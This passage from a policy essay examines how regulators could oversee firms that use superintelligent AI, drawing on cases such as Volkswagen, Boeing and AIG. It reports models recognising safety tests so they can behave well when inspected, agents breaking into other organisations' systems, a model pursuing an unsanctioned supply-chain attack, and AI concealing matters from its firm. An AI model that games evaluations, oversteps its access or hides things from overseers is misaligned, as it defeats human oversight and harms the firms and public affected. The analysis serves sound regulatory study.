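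The paper's better evidence is about tests. It cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs may not let an evaluator predict how it will behave in use. Whoever controls an obedient AI could order it to behave well whenever it detected an inspector. Volkswagen had to know the official test schedules in advance to cheat this way, but a superintelligent AI could work out what an inspector was likely to try.

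### Why checking can be easier than devising

Regulators can sometimes check an answer without being as capable as whoever produced it. An airline, for example, must assign thousands of crew members to flights while giving everyone enough rest. Finding a cheap timetable is very hard, but a clerk can check each person's rest hours one by one, even if a superintelligent AI produced a timetable that no human could have devised. Similarly, a simple program can verify mathematical proofs written in a suitable form, and Taylor pointed out that outsiders could check this summer's AI proofs without trusting the company.

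An airline timetable is easy to check because the rules are a finite list and the airline has to show that it meets each one. This is a good reason to doubt that superior intelligence makes oversight impossible, but it depends on the firm having to prove that it complies. When a firm hides a fault, the regulator has to find it. If a firm submits a million lines of code with one deliberate flaw and officials read 1% of them at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. The tampered securities that Arora and colleagues described were easy to build and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to detect. Regulators are therefore better off with rules that make the firm prove its product safe.

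Such proofs cover only part of what regulators care about. A proof that a timetable is legal does not show that the crews fly it, just as a flawless statistical analysis is worthless if the patient records are false. The companion paper also notes that an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. No one has formally defined "will not help anyone build a weapon" in a way that a program could verify.

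There can also be too much work to check, even when each piece is easy to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that programmers saved about a billion sets of changes on the code-hosting site GitHub in all of 2025, and that by mid-2026 the site was handling 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Suppose a change takes five hours to write and one hour to check. When people wrote 1,000 changes, they spent 5,000 hours writing and 1,000 hours checking. If AI now writes 14,000 changes, checking them takes 14,000 hours, nearly three times as long as people used to spend writing.

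Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. AI could take over more of that review, but a regulator would then be relying on one of the firm's AI systems to check another.

### Exhaust, money and electricity

The engineers who caught Volkswagen measured the nitrogen oxides its cars emitted, without reading the software. A car with a cleverer engine computer would have emitted the same gas. Nuclear inspectors also do not need to be as capable as the people they inspect, because they count centrifuges and test samples for traces of uranium. AIG's position became known when its trading partners asked for cash, which is hard to fake for long.

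Superintelligent AI would still need computer chips and electricity. Suppose a developer declares three training runs that account for 60% of the power its data centres use. An official with an electricity meter can ask about the other 40% without knowing anything about AI. The same kind of question would have exposed Repo 105, where the daily average did not match the quarter-end figure.

Regulators can learn less from meters about AI than about nuclear weapons, because the quantity of enriched uranium is itself a large part of the danger. Electricity use shows that a system is running but not whether it is designing medicines or faking trial data. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, and better software keeps reducing the hardware a given task needs.

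A firm advised by superintelligent AI could also choose wrongdoing that leaves no trace, or that its victims cannot recognise, as in the drug trials. It could take €10 from each of 30 million customers, making €300 million while leaving each customer with a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Physical and financial measurement would still work for pollution, crashes, explosions and large unpaid debts, but it would be less useful for detecting wrongdoing by a careful firm.

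Detection also doesn't guarantee action. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the nuclear inspections, found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. The treaty allows members to withdraw on 90 days' notice, and North Korea left in 2003.

### Leverage without equal insight

California's regulators never found the cheat in Volkswagen's code, but they got the company to explain itself by refusing to certify the next year's cars until it did. The companion paper argues more generally that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works internally. In the paper's ratings, regulators' powers of correction depended more on the quality of the law than on how capable the system was. The FDA, for example, lets makers of AI-enabled devices specify in advance which changes they will make, and any change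 outside that plan triggers a new review.

Superintelligent AI would leave much of the old problem unchanged, because in five of the thirteen cases the regulator knew enough to act but lacked the authority or the will. The FAA, for example, already had its own estimate of the likely deaths when it decided to keep the 737 MAX flying, so superintelligent AI at Boeing would not have made that decision any less informed.

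But leverage works only if officials are willing to use it, and superintelligent AI could make them less willing. It would produce excellent arguments for the firm's position, and Hakenes and Schnabel's model suggests that officials may approve what they cannot follow rather than admit they do not understand it. It would also be useful enough that governments might come to depend on it. Rost describes how legislatures that see an AI outperform human institutions might lawfully hand it one task after another until little remained for the institutions to do. The FAA's delegation to Boeing grew in a similar way. A government that relied on one firm's AI for its hospitals and defence would hesitate to switch it off.

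Courts also expect regulators to give reasons. California's regulators could justify withholding the certificate because they had road measurements and repeated laboratory tests. A regulator that can order a shutdown but has no evidence must either act on suspicion, which invites abuse, or wait. Requiring approval in advance avoids this choice by making the firm supply the evidence, but it delays useful products and gives the approving officials a great deal of power.

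### Firms' mistakes and regulators' own AI

Some past failures were blunders, such as AIG's ignorance of its own collateral clauses and JPMorgan's spreadsheet error. An AI that read every contract and checked every formula would probably have caught both. Firms that understood their own risks would cause fewer such disasters and have more to report to a regulator who asked.

The remaining cases would be mostly deliberate, and the firms would make fewer slips, such as a trader's email comparing an accounting trick to a drug. AI could also let an owner stay ignorant in a new way, by telling it to raise profits and deliberately not asking how. Laws that punish people only for what they knew or intended would not reach that owner. Lawmakers could make people and firms liable for whatever their AI does, as many countries already make owners liable for the damage their animals cause.

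Regulators may also have powerful AI, which would help with the skill and resource gaps. It could read every document a firm submits and redo every analysis. How much it helped would depend largely on who built it. If several developers are about equally advanced, a regulator could use one company's model to examine another's, and each company would have a motive to expose its rival. If one firm is well ahead, the regulator would have to use an inferior model or rely on the firm's own, which the firm would control. A government could build its own system, but then one organisation would hold both public authority and superintelligent AI, and someone would have to oversee it. Even an equally capable AI would not fill the data gap, because it could not analyse records that the firm had never kept or had destroyed.

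### Which past remedies would survive

The table applies these arguments to remedies from the earlier cases, assuming that a firm's principal uses obedient superintelligent AI to hide wrongdoing. The entries are judgements that nobody has tested.

| Remedy | Where regulators or outsiders used it | What it depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and paying informants | Frauds against the US government | People who know | Much weaker, because few people know |
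| Measuring physical effects | Volkswagen | A harm that instruments can detect | Survives for such harms |
| Compulsory public registers | Drug trials | Officials knowing what should be listed | Survives for missing entries, weaker against false ones |
| Redoing the firm's analysis | FDA reviews, bank stress tests | Genuine data | Weaker, unless officials can compare the data with records held elsewhere |
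| Simple limits that ignore the firm's model | Bank leverage ratio | A quantity that is hard to disguise | Survives, but firms would find more devices like Repo 105 |
| Refusing approval | New drugs, Volkswagen's 2016 cars | Legal power and the will to use it | Survives if officials stay independent |
| Fines for hidden violations | Most of the cases | A fair chance of detection | Largely fails |
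| Delegating checks to the firm's staff | Boeing | Employees who will speak up | Fails if obedient AI replaces them |

Officials who redo a firm's analysis could adapt that remedy by also checking the data at its source. A superintelligent AI could probably invent trial patients whose records would pass every statistical test, but it could not so easily change the paper files and people's memories at 50 hospitals. An inspector could visit a few of those hospitals at random and compare what they found with the company's database. In the remedies that fare best in the table, officials or third parties hold some of the evidence themselves, or the firm earns nothing until it satisfies them.

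### If the AI does not always obey

The assumption of perfect obedience overstates the firm's control over its AI. In the 2026 incidents, agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. On 23 October, UK AISI published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

An AI that hides something from the firm it works for can be worse for a regulator than one that obeys. No person knows the secret, so no one can leak it, and fines for concealment have no effect on a firm that doesn't know. Officials would depend on outside victims, physical traces and the firm's monitoring, as Australia did when OpenAI searched its old records.

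The firm's interests move closer to the regulator's, however, because neither wants an AI that ignores instructions. A duty to monitor AI agents and report what they do should meet less resistance than a duty to confess deliberate wrongdoing. But a firm racing its competitors may accept risks that the public would not.

A principal who plans to replace people with AI also has more to fear from the AI disobeying. A reader commenting on the post by Davidson and colleagues argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use people to control it. Similarly, a company that dismisses its accountants to keep a secret loses the people who might have noticed the AI falsifying the accounts for its own reasons. A cautious principal might therefore keep more staff, which would raise the chance of a leak.

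Regulators would welcome some disobedience by AI. Like a conscientious employee, an AI could refuse to falsify a safety report, or go further and report the request. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such reports. An AI that found evidence of wrongdoing by its maker would first tell the maker's compliance staff. It could go to an independent auditor or the regulator if the staff failed to act, or immediately if the matter was urgent. The report would count as protected whistleblowing only if the AI had legitimate access to the information and the claim was consistent with the evidence. Investigators would refer to the AI by a pseudonym and keep its identity sealed.

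Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of software that asks website visitors for consent to collect their data. If the site collected data without consent, the software would tell the company, then an auditor, and finally users and regulators. The researchers expect companies to resist because the feature costs money, gives up their information advantage, and could let attackers extract secrets through the reporting channel. False reports are also a risk, because with tens of thousands of agents at work, even one false accusation per 1,000 cases would swamp a regulator.

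A firm that meant to break the law would remove the reporting channel, much as developers already keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for internal use. The law would have to require the channel in every version and let inspectors test the copy that the firm actually runs, which they could do only if they knew that copy existed.
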